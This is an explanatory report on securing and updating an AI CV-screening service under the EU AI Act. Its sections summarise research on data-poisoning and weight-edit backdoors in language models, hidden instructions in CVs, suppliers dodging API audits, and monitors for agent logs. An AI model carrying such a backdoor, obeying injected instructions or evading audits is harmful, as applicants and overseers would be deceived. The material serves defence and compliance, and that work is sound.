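OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A rollout spread over weeks would have reached far fewer people before Sunday.

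The CV-screening provider can switch back to the old release faster, as long as it still has every part of it. The prompt and filters are small files that it can keep, but it can use the old model version only while the supplier offers it. The provider should also practise switching back. Before a real switch, it should save the faulty release and its logs, because investigators may need them.

Rolling back a bad release doesn't reverse the rejections already sent or the interview places already given to other people. The log records which applications the release scored, so the provider can score them again with the old release and tell employers which applicants would have had a different result.

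### Poisoned models with valid signatures

A valid signature on a model shows who released it, but the maker may have signed a model that somebody else had already corrupted. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants documents in the training data. Some of these attacks create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model passes ordinary tests that lack the trigger.

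*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning a large model took about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

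The backdoors in the study made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The study therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that somebody could plant a phrase in a commercial model that earns any CV containing it a score of 95. The 400 test CVs would not reveal such a backdoor, because none of them would contain the phrase.

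The risk is more direct if the provider trains an adapter on past applications, since outsiders wrote those documents. Souly and colleagues also poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, during further fine-tuning, so that it complied with harmful requests only after a trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The provider therefore cannot count on honest applications to dilute a few dishonest ones. An attacker would still have to get high scores attached to the poisoned CVs in the training data, which is harder than submitting them.

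Attackers can also insert a backdoor after training by editing a small number of weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied such edits in 14 model families and concluded that they create risks that conventional provenance checks do not cover. Checking the publisher's signature does reveal edits made after signing. It does not help if the publisher made the edit, or if a provider downloads a re-uploaded copy signed by the editor.

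Methods for finding backdoors exist but are immature. Tanveer combines several, including comparison with reference weights and a search for triggers. Results on one model, Gemma-2, depended on how the search was configured. *ToxScreen* (2026) examines what an auditor can find without the training data. Some of its poisoned models scored very differently on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak, so a backdoor may leave traces in ordinary behaviour. Both approaches need the model's weights, which the CV-screening provider does not have, so it can only ask its supplier what checks the supplier carried out.

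The provider can still limit what a triggered model can do. If the gateway sends no message until a recruiter has released the list, a secret phrase can move an applicant to the top of the list but cannot trigger an invitation.

### Contract terms for changes by the supplier

Most suppliers sell access to a model under two kinds of name, a general one that points to the latest version and a dated one that is meant to stay fixed. The provider should use the dated name, although the supplier will eventually retire that version and may change how it runs the model without changing the name.

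The written agreement under Article 25(4) gives the provider a legal basis for asking for more. In Osborne Clarke's text, the help it specifies must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but the article doesn't mention version changes, so the parties have to work out the terms. Useful ones would include:

- a fixed version, with at least 90 days' notice before the supplier retires it
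- access to the old and new versions side by side during that period, so that the provider can run its comparison
- notice of changes to safety filters, hidden instructions and numerical precision, since suppliers sometimes store weights with fewer digits to save money
- prompt notice of security incidents and of faults that affected answers
- access to the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which make later tests more sensitive.

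A small company has little leverage over a large model supplier and will probably have to choose among standard contracts. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which could help. But the sentence that allows this mentions only suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes", while the duty itself also names AI models. The recommended terms might therefore not cover AI models unless the AI Office treats them as components.

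Suppliers that publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt from the duty to make an agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Taken literally, the rule requires a provider that downloads openly licensed weights for such a model to have a written agreement with their publisher. It is unclear whether the licence would be enough. The provider does at least have its own copy of the weights, which nobody upstream can change.

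### Detecting a model change from its answers

Contract terms do not help against changes that the supplier has not noticed. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded answers from its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and introduces one of several statistical tests for changes in a hosted model.

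*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early test of whether a hosted model matches a trusted copy. The test checks whether answers from the two models resemble each other less than answers from the same model do. With about ten answers per prompt, its median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

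A supplier can secretly save money by replacing the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that test prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a supplier that recognises them could send them to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based on answers alone withstand some evasions but not others, and that tests using word probabilities give stronger guarantees.

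Honest suppliers cause a different difficulty. They choose their own temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, and may add instructions of their own, so their answers differ from a reference copy for innocent reasons. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to allow for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising that copy finds each returned answer:

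`z(T) = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)`

Here s_t is the surprise at word *t*, which is large when the copy gave that word a low probability. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the copy's predictions at temperature T. An honest supplier's settings shift the scores of all answers together, so the tester picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. Answers from another model tend to remain outliers. The tester counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations would produce.

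The table gives the power of a 200-request test when the supplier answers some requests with a model closely related to the advertised one.

| Advertised model and type of request | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, ordinary use | 95% | 100% | 100% |

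Each test costs less than $0.16 in fees, and repeating it makes a substitution easier to detect. Four independent tests, each with a power of 33%, would all miss the substitution only about 20% of the time (0.67⁴). The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest services, but at 6.9% a weekly test would produce three or four false alarms a year.

*API-TAIL* calibrated the older tests from Gao and colleagues and the 2025 rank-based paper to tolerate honest variation. The calibrated tests detected nothing at 10% replacement, though *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of them. *API-TAIL*'s own test also missed 10% replacement in ordinary use, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release as served by Qwen's developer.

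All of this requires a copy of the advertised weights, so it suits a provider that rents an open model from a hosting company, but not one whose supplier keeps the weights secret. B3IT, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the model's answers. However, it compares the model with its own past behaviour, so it cannot show whether the model was the right one to begin with.

B3IT looks for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first word, but with these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change in the weights is enough to make only one of them appear. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then repeats each prompt three times at every check. If the model has not changed and the two words are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will agree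 by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in about one in a thousand checks (1/4⁵), which is why the method averages over several prompts.

In trials on nine small open models, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best competing method that also relied only on the models' answers reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT scored 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI explained one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, so customers who specified the old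 model by name and had not read the changelog were using the new one without knowing it.

A dishonest supplier could easily recognise B3IT's very short prompts. This is probably a minor concern for the CV screener, because a supplier that changes a model carelessly has no reason to disguise the change. Some services hide the model's reasoning, including the first word. The team found suitable prompts on only 78% of the 131 services it searched. The method also reacts to changes that affect no applicant, such as new server hardware.

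The provider can therefore run B3IT every hour as a cheap check and score the 400 pairs of test CVs again when it flags a change. If the scores match those of the signed release, the provider can record the change and keep using the model. If they have shifted, the supplier has in effect installed an update that nobody at the provider approved. The provider should then pause messages to applicants and either put the changed model through the same tests as any other release or switch to another fixed version that has already passed them.

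## Deciding whether an update needs a new conformity assessment

A release can pass all of the provider's tests and still be unlawful to use, because some changes oblige the provider to repeat the conformity assessment. The Act calls such a change a substantial modification. The definition in Article 3(23) covers changes to a system already on the market or in service, and it amounts to three questions:

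1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15? If so, it is substantial.
3. If compliance stays the same, does the change modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is substantial. Otherwise it is an ordinary update.

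Annex IV, point 6, requires the technical documentation to describe relevant changes over the system's life, even when they do not require a new conformity assessment.

### Compliance and intended purpose

The main difficulty is the word "affected" in Article 3(23). Almost any update slightly changes some measure of accuracy or robustness, and read literally, the word covers improvements too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, proposes asking whether a change creates new or greater risks through new functions, or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series, and a lenient threshold would suit them, but the proposal also has support in older law.

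That support comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. It treats a modified product as new if the original risk assessment did not foresee the modification and either the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Under this approach, a change that only lowers the risk is not substantial. Recital 128 of the Act is stricter. It mentions changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Read literally, it would require a new assessment if the CV screener moved to a different operating system, even if every score stayed the same. The Blue Guide's approach seems more sensible, but a provider that relies on it should keep the test results showing that the risk did not increase.

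In Osborne Clarke's text, Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider states in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials". A new brochure can therefore change the purpose even if the software stays the same. For example, the provider might assess the screener for entry-level jobs in shops and then advertise it for choosing managers. CERRE considers a move from one use listed in Annex III to another to be substantial, but finds the law unclear when the purpose grows within a single listed use, as it does here. The provider would do better to describe the range of jobs broadly at the start, and test for all of them, than to argue later about whether the change is substantial.

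### Who has to repeat the assessment

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if it stays with its current customer. The provider of a CV screener carries out this assessment itself, without a notified body. According to the Blue Guide, the provider does not have to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the modification does not affect. If only the e-mail tool has changed, most of the evidence on training data can stay as it is.

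The provider also decides whether an update needs a new assessment, and nobody outside the company reviews that decision in advance. It should therefore record its answers to the three questions for each release, along with the test results that support them. If an authority later disagrees, the record will show why the provider decided as it did.

A limited rollout makes it less clear when the assessment must be done. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that an authority could see a trial within an existing service either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 permits real-world tests under certain conditions, including a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. If a release is a substantial modification, the provider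 should finish the assessment before using the new version for even one vacancy in twenty. Running the new version in the background without using its scores is easier to defend, because no applicant's result depends on it.

An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) and must do the assessment. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a screening system for job applicants. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered them.

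The outcome is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through an interface the vendor supplied. The CERRE paper leaves this case open, noting that the risks can shift even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor can settle most such cases beforehand by assessing a range of settings and blocking all others. Any cut-off within that range is then a planned change, and the retailer remains a deployer.

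Once the employer has become the provider, the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it remains responsible for its other customers' systems. It must cooperate with the employer under Article 25(2). In June, CERRE asked for guidance on what this cooperation includes. The July amendment partly answered this by requiring the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. An authority can fine it for refusing. The duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, but this exception can hardly help the provider of a CV screener, which is high-risk from the start.

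CERRE found nothing in the Act that directly requires the employer to tell the original provider about a modification. In a hosted service, the provider can see new settings in its own log. But if the employer exports the scores and uses them for promotions, the provider may never find out, so the contract should require the employer to notify the provider.

Article 25(1)(c), on systems that become high-risk through a new purpose, is harder to apply to general assistants. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on one clearly becomes a provider. In another of CERRE's examples, personnel staff rank candidates by hand but use the company's assistant to summarise CVs, and some also have it compare candidates systematically. A low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many employers into providers. The comparisons seem much closer to that threshold than the summaries, because they evaluate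 the applicants. An agent with access to the personnel files might even start comparing applicants as part of a broader task that nobody thought of as recruitment. The article gives no clear answer for that case, because it is written on the assumption that somebody modified the purpose.

### Planning changes in advance

A provider that expects frequent updates can plan them in the initial assessment. Annex IV, point 2(f), then requires a detailed description of these pre-determined changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. It does not prescribe a format, but the description is usable only if someone who did not write it can decide whether it covers a given release.

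Suppose the provider assessed a version of the screener that includes a small ranking model of its own, which adjusts the language model's scores. The description for retraining it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights every three months; same inputs and design; no new tools |
| Data | Applications and interview results from the past twelve months, for the kinds of job already assessed |
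| Tests | 400 pairs of CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave; a fixed set of CVs with hidden instructions |
| Limits | Average effect of the leave within 1 point of its value in the assessed release; no more successful hidden instructions than in that release |
| Rollback | Return to the last release within the limits, then rescore the affected applications |

Each release is checked against the limits by comparing it with the assessed release, not the previous one, because small changes add up. If each release were compared with its predecessor, ten releases could each lower the scores of people returning from leave by 0.9 points, a total of 9 points, without breaking the rule. The provider should also know how often its tests will miss a breach. With the standard error of 0.3 points from the earlier example, a test of a release that actually lowers the scores by 1.5 points would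 show a drop of less than 1 point about 5% of the time.

A vague plan, such as "the provider may update the model from time to time", would defeat the purpose of the assessment. Providers have a reason to plan broadly, because they need not reassess changes they have already planned, and CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice. Annex IV limits how broad the plan can be by requiring detail. Point 2(g) also requires dated and signed test reports, including reports on pre-determined changes. The provider cannot test a future model, but it can try out the planned procedure on two existing versions and file the results.

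Even a good plan covers only the provider's own system. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may now work worse because its developers calibrated it to the old estimates. An employer may also have a separate tool that invites everyone with a score above 60 to a video interview. The provider should tell such customers when the scoring scale changes.

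The exemption for pre-determined changes may also not cover the CV screener. Under the second subparagraph of Article 43(4), such changes are not substantial modifications, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Recital 128 explains learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. The CV screener doesn't adapt automatically, since its engineers retrain a model, test it and release it.

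Ordinary releases also seem to be exempt if they were planned in the initial conformity assessment. Article 3(23) excludes changes "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" without mentioning learning, and it applies throughout the Act. Annex IV, point 2(f), isn't limited to learning systems either. It would also be strange to exempt changes that no human reviews but reassess the same changes when engineers have tested them first. One objection is that this reading makes the special rule for learning systems unnecessary, and courts are reluctant to treat part of a law as pointless. But the rule would still be useful for confirming that a system may change without anybody approving each step.

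CERRE seems to share this view. It treats anticipated changes and the rule for learning systems as separate ways to avoid a new assessment, and it accepts a "pre-declared change control plan" for an ordinary vendor's update. Planned releases therefore probably don't need a new assessment, under Article 3(23), though a cautious provider should describe them in as much detail as Article 43(4) requires for learning systems.

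### Five changes to the CV screener

| Change | Could the provider plan it? | Effect on compliance or purpose | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch for the text extractor | Yes, as a category | Better security | No |
| Retrained ranking model | Yes, with limits | Possible shifts in accuracy or between groups | Only if outside the plan and the shift is significant |
| New upstream model | Partly | Changes most test results | Probably, unless a detailed plan covers it |
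| Tool that sends rejections unaided | Only by assessing it from the start | Weaker human oversight; the system decides instead of advising | Yes |
| Tightened filter for hidden text | Yes, with limits | Better security, but may stop honest applicants | Usually not |

The security patch fixes a vulnerability that let a specially made PDF run code on the server. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification similarly, the test is whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or severity of a known risk. A patch that only fixes a vulnerability should pass easily, but this one may have other effects. If the new extractor reads two-column CVs in the wrong order, some applicants will lose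 points, so even an urgent patch needs to be checked against the test CVs.

Retraining the ranking model within the plan above does not require a new assessment. Without a plan, whether one is required depends on the results of the retraining. CERRE describes the same case: a personnel department retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. It suggests guidelines could set numerical thresholds where feasible, but does not propose any. A shift of 0.2 points in the parental-leave test is within the margin of error and hardly affects compliance, while a shift of 3 points very likely affects it. The provider has to use its judgement for shifts between those values.

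A new upstream model changes how the screener reads every CV, how accurately it scores and how well it resists hidden instructions. According to CERRE, whether this requires a new conformity assessment depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change. A plan seems defensible if it covers the same supplier's next minor version and sets fixed tests and limits, but not if it allows any model from any supplier, since a very different model may have weaknesses that the old tests don't cover. The provider also has to complete any new assessment within the supplier's notice period, because it can't go back to the old version once that has been withdrawn.

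If the supplier changes the model unannounced, the screener may undergo a substantial modification before the provider knows of it. The definition in Article 3(23) does not depend on who made the change. Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) might even make the supplier the provider of the screener, as a third party that modified it. That would be an odd result for a company that may not know the screener exists, and an authority would more likely pursue the original provider.

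Of the five updates, the tool that sends rejections unaided most clearly needs a new assessment. Until now, a recruiter had to release every message. Removing that step weakens the human oversight required by Article 14, and an instruction hidden in a CV could trigger an e-mail that nobody has checked. The system's purpose arguably changes too, from helping a recruiter decide to making the decision, although both uses fall under the same point of Annex III. The provider doesn't need to settle whether the purpose has changed, because the effect on oversight is enough to require a new assessment. The provider could have included the tool in the initial assessment as an optional setting, but it would have had to show that the system complied with the setting switched on. Data protection law separately restricts making decisions this important without human involvement.

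The tightened filter makes the system safer against prompt injection, but CERRE lists changes to filters among those that can alter a system's risks. Some CV templates contain invisible text for innocent reasons. If the filter wrongly stops 3% of honest CVs, about six of the 212 applicants in the earlier example would be missing from the ranking, and they may disproportionately be people who use a particular template or assistive software. The provider can avoid most of this harm by sending the stopped CVs to a recruiter, but it should set a limit on their number, because a recruiter who receives fifty a day will stop reading them carefully.

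### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts a CV screener launched before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the 2026 amending regulation is stricter and describes the exemption as lasting only while the design remains unchanged. The article prevails over the recital, so correcting a typing error in the prompt does not end the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the three questions also help decide whether a change is significant.

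They do not fit perfectly, however, because an exempt system has usually had no initial conformity assessment in which its provider could have planned for changes. Each change therefore has to qualify by its effects alone. Switching to a new upstream model, which an assessed provider might have planned for, would probably end an older system's exemption.

This gives providers a reason to put off security improvements. Suppose that complying with the high-risk duties would cost a provider a one-time €200,000. Moving the e-mail tool behind a separate gateway would cost €30,000 and save the provider an expected €60,000 in losses from attacks. The move is worthwhile by itself, but it changes the software architecture, which is the example given in recital 128. If the change ends the exemption, the total cost is €230,000, and the provider will probably leave the tool where it is. Applicants bear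 much of the damage from a successful attack, which the provider's calculation leaves out.

Patches don't count as significant changes, so providers can keep fixing known vulnerabilities, and data protection law requires appropriate security for applicants' data in any case. This argument is weaker for larger redesigns, which often improve security more than any patch.

At least for systems built on a hosted model, a better reply is that the exemption will not last long anyway. If the supplier retires the model in eighteen months and its replacement ends the exemption, the redesign only makes the provider spend the €200,000 eighteen months earlier, which costs about €22,000 at an interest rate of 8%. The redesign then costs €52,000 in total, less than the €60,000 it saves. The incentive to wait remains strong for providers that hold their own copy of the weights and can run them indefinitely.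 That incentive ends by August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

Guidelines could reduce the problem by confirming that changes made only for security do not end the exemption. Providers would then be tempted to call every redesign a security measure. An authority could ask them to show that the scores on a fixed set of CVs stayed the same, as they usually should after a redesign made only for security.

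### Guidelines that have yet to appear

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. According to the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it was to develop them in 2026, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. The Commission's main page on the Act, which reflects the July amendment, presents guidance on prohibited practices, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on modification. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, also lists guidance on updates to systems already on the market, which could clarify Article 111(2).

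CERRE wants the guidelines to combine general criteria with categories of changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards, and the people responsible for it. It also proposes lists of changes that usually are or are not substantial, following the EU's guidance on medical-device software, which has worked examples and a flowchart. The lists would probably help most, because engineers could use them without a lawyer. However, they would need regular revision, and engineers could not tell from a list whether a particular retraining had shifted the scores.

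The same paper argues that routine updates should generally not need a new assessment, because a strict rule would discourage improvements. To stop small updates from adding up unnoticed, it suggests that the CERRE proposal's "backstop mechanism" could require providers to reassess periodically whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification. It acknowledges that this would add work. The extra work should be modest for a provider that already compares every release with the assessed one, but considerable if it has only compared each release with the last.

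A change counts as planned only if the initial assessment covered it, so a provider launching a new system in December 2027 has to write its plan before then. If the guidelines come out later and call for more detail, the provider may have to repeat the whole assessment to get a plan that meets them.

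## Detecting anomalies in recorded actions

Anomaly detection is needed to notice when somebody logs in with a recruiter's stolen password and uses the service as designed. Signatures, release tests and conformity assessments do not help here, because they deal with changes that the provider intends to make. Anomaly detection also supports the people who oversee the system under Article 14(4)(a).

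### Four methods on the CV screener's log

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, divides anomaly detectors for AI agents into two families. The first computes explicit signals from the records, such as counts or the order of events, and includes fixed rules, statistical baselines and next-event prediction. The second uses a language model to judge the records in context.

A fixed rule checks one record, or a few linked ones, against a condition written in advance. One rule for the CV screener could compare the manifest hash in each record with that of the signed release. Another could look for e-mails with no earlier record of a recruiter releasing the list. Each alert identifies the rule and the record, so whoever receives it knows at once what is wrong. Such rules rarely raise false alarms, because honest work should never break them, but they detect only problems their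 author anticipated. For example, a recruiter who moves a friend from fortieth place to third breaks no rule as long as the reason field is filled in.

A statistical baseline compares counts or averages over a period with those from the past. Suppose account u-5f2c normally makes three overrides a week and made twelve last week. If overrides occurred independently at a steady rate, twelve or more would happen by chance in about one week in 14,000. The baseline outputs this probability, and the provider decides how low it must be to trigger an alert. With 2,000 recruiters on the service, chance alone would produce a count this high about once every seven weeks. In practice it would happen more often, because recruiters have busy periods and make overrides in batches.

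The same method works for distributions, so the provider can compare this month's scores for applicants returning from parental leave with those from the signed release's tests. But averages can hide an anomaly. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) converted each step of an agent's record into a vector of numbers, averaged the vectors in each record and searched for outliers among the averages. The F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alerts that were correct, stayed below 0.70 out of 1 because averaging diluted the anomalous steps.

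A next-event model uses the latest events in a session to estimate the probability of each event that could follow. The simplest version counts how often each event came next in past cases. Suppose that in 10,000 cases, after the last CV was scored, a recruiter opened the list 9,700 times, the job criteria were changed 298 times and an e-mail was sent twice. The estimated probability of an e-mail at that point is 0.0002. If the provider has set the alert threshold at 0.001, an e-mail triggers an alert. The model would therefore flag a script that sends rejections before anyone has opened the list, even if nobody had written a rule against it. It would miss a manipulated score followed by an ordinary release, because the content is wrong but the sequence of events is normal.

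A language model that acts as a judge takes all the records of a session and a description of the task, and returns a verdict with an explanation that cites particular records. It might detect that a recruiter gave "relevant volunteer work" as the reason for promoting five applicants whose CVs mention none, which no count would reveal. But it is the slowest and most expensive method, and its verdicts can be poor. In the *TrajAD* (2026) experiments, general-purpose models had difficulty telling anomalous agent records from normal ones.

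| Attack or misuse | Fixed rules | Statistical baseline | Next-event model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text raises one score | Only if a filter recognises the text | No | No | Possibly, if it can read the CV |
| Hidden text triggers an e-mail | Yes, if no recruiter released the list | Only in bulk | Yes | Usually |
| Somebody adds a line to the live prompt | Yes, through the hash | Yes, after enough scores | No | Seldom |
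| Intruder exports thousands of applications | If a limit exists | Yes | Often | Often |
| Recruiter favours a friend | No | Only if repeated | No | Sometimes, from the stated reason |

Some misuse cannot be detected by any of the four. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differed, so a detector that ignored the service's identity had to flag both or neither. Similarly, a recruiter who promotes a friend and one who promotes a deserving stranger can leave identical records. Telling them apart requires information that is not in the log, such as whether the recruiter knows the candidate.

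### DeepLog and its test data

DeepLog, published in 2017, was an influential next-event model. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) explains that DeepLog uses an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to predict the type of the next log event from a window of recent ones. DeepLog reports an anomaly if the actual event is not among the likely candidates. A separate network predicts the values inside the event and the time since the previous one. On the CV screener's log, DeepLog might flag a list that a recruiter released four seconds after opening it.

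DeepLog and many later detectors did very well on a handful of public datasets, but those datasets turned out to be easy. HDFS, a widely used dataset from a distributed file system, has only 29 types of event. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) found only 589 distinct combinations of event counts across its 575,061 sessions, and all but 0.04% of the sessions share their combination with another session. A lookup table that ignores the order of events could therefore perform well. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger had already concluded in a 2024 review of such datasets that most of the anomalies have little to do with order and that simple methods find them.

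HDFS is also an unrealistic model of rare attacks, since 2.93% of its sessions are anomalous, whereas an attack on the CV screener might account for one action in 100,000.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the CV screener grows twentyfold, to 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are malicious. The detector finds 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

`true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9`

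`false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000`

Only about 1% of the alerts are true positives. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day, or the full shifts of ten or eleven people.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add a tenth of a true alert and remove no false ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% would leave ten false alerts, and half of all alerts would then be true. Axelsson (1999) argued on these grounds in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The fallacy is to think that an alert from a 99% accurate detector is 99% likely to be right, ignoring how rare intrusions are.

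Grouping actions can reduce the work of reviewing alerts. Detectors usually begin by dividing the log into sessions or time windows, according to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models. Suppose the million actions form 20,000 sessions of 50 actions each, with five of the ten malicious actions in each of two intruders' sessions. Random false alerts would be spread over about 976 sessions, so grouping them by session would barely reduce the work. Requiring at least two alerts in a session would reduce it much more, because a session without malicious actions has only about a 0.12% chance of producing that many.

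A second, slower check can then examine the remaining sessions. The last row of the table shows the result if this check confirms 80% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms.

| What reaches a person | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged action | 1,000 | 10 actions | 84 hours |
| Every session with an alert | 976 | 2 sessions | 82 hours |
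| Sessions with two or more alerts | 24 | 2 sessions | 2 hours |
| The same sessions after a second check | 2.4 | 1.6 sessions on average | 20 minutes |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that false alerts are independent. A recruiter who works at night might trigger a false alert with every action, in which case a second alert adds no information. The two-alert rule also misses an intruder who needs only one action, such as exporting every application. The second check should use different evidence, such as the mail server's own count, because two detectors that read the same fields tend to make the same mistakes.

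The provider can also vary the threshold with the risk of the action. Suppose 50,000 of the million actions are hard to undo or affect many people, such as messages, exports and changes to settings, and eight of the ten malicious actions are among them. The provider keeps the sensitive threshold for these. For everything else, it accepts a 60% detection rate in return for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. It then gets about 60 false alerts and 9 true ones a day. This seems a good trade-off, but somebody has to decide which actions count as low-risk, and an attacker may guess which ones they are.

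### Three detectors for AI agents

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used past records to learn the order in which an agent normally calls its tools. A language model then summarised when each sequence is appropriate, for example that knee pain leads to the orthopaedics department. The detector first checks whether a new record follows a normal order, then whether its content fits the summary. The team tested it on simulated agents for clinic triage and company purchasing. The clinic agent is fairly similar to the CV screener, since both read free text and sort people through a regular series of steps.

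Better detection sometimes came with more false alarms. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, *TraceAegis* found 97% of the abnormal clinic records, compared with 78% for the model alone, but false alarms rose from about 6 to 23 in 300 normal records. With DeepSeek-V3, false alarms fell. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the detector found 132 of 140 sequence anomalies that an internal team had planted.

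*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) addresses sequences in which every step looks safe, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and e-mailing the summary outside the company. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. The monitor uses these to assign one of five risk levels, then estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps from past records of similar tasks.

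The monitor greatly outperformed a keyword rule and a language model that judged each step, but the choice of tasks may explain this. All 100 communication records and 80 of the 100 data-handling records contained violations, compared with 6 of the 157 records of technical work. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at the actions, would have found 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe records. The monitor found 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%, so the study doesn't show that following the sequence improved detection. The study's definition of a violation also wouldn't work for the CV screener, because it covers any e-mail sent after reading sensitive data, regardless of content, and would therefore include every interview invitation.

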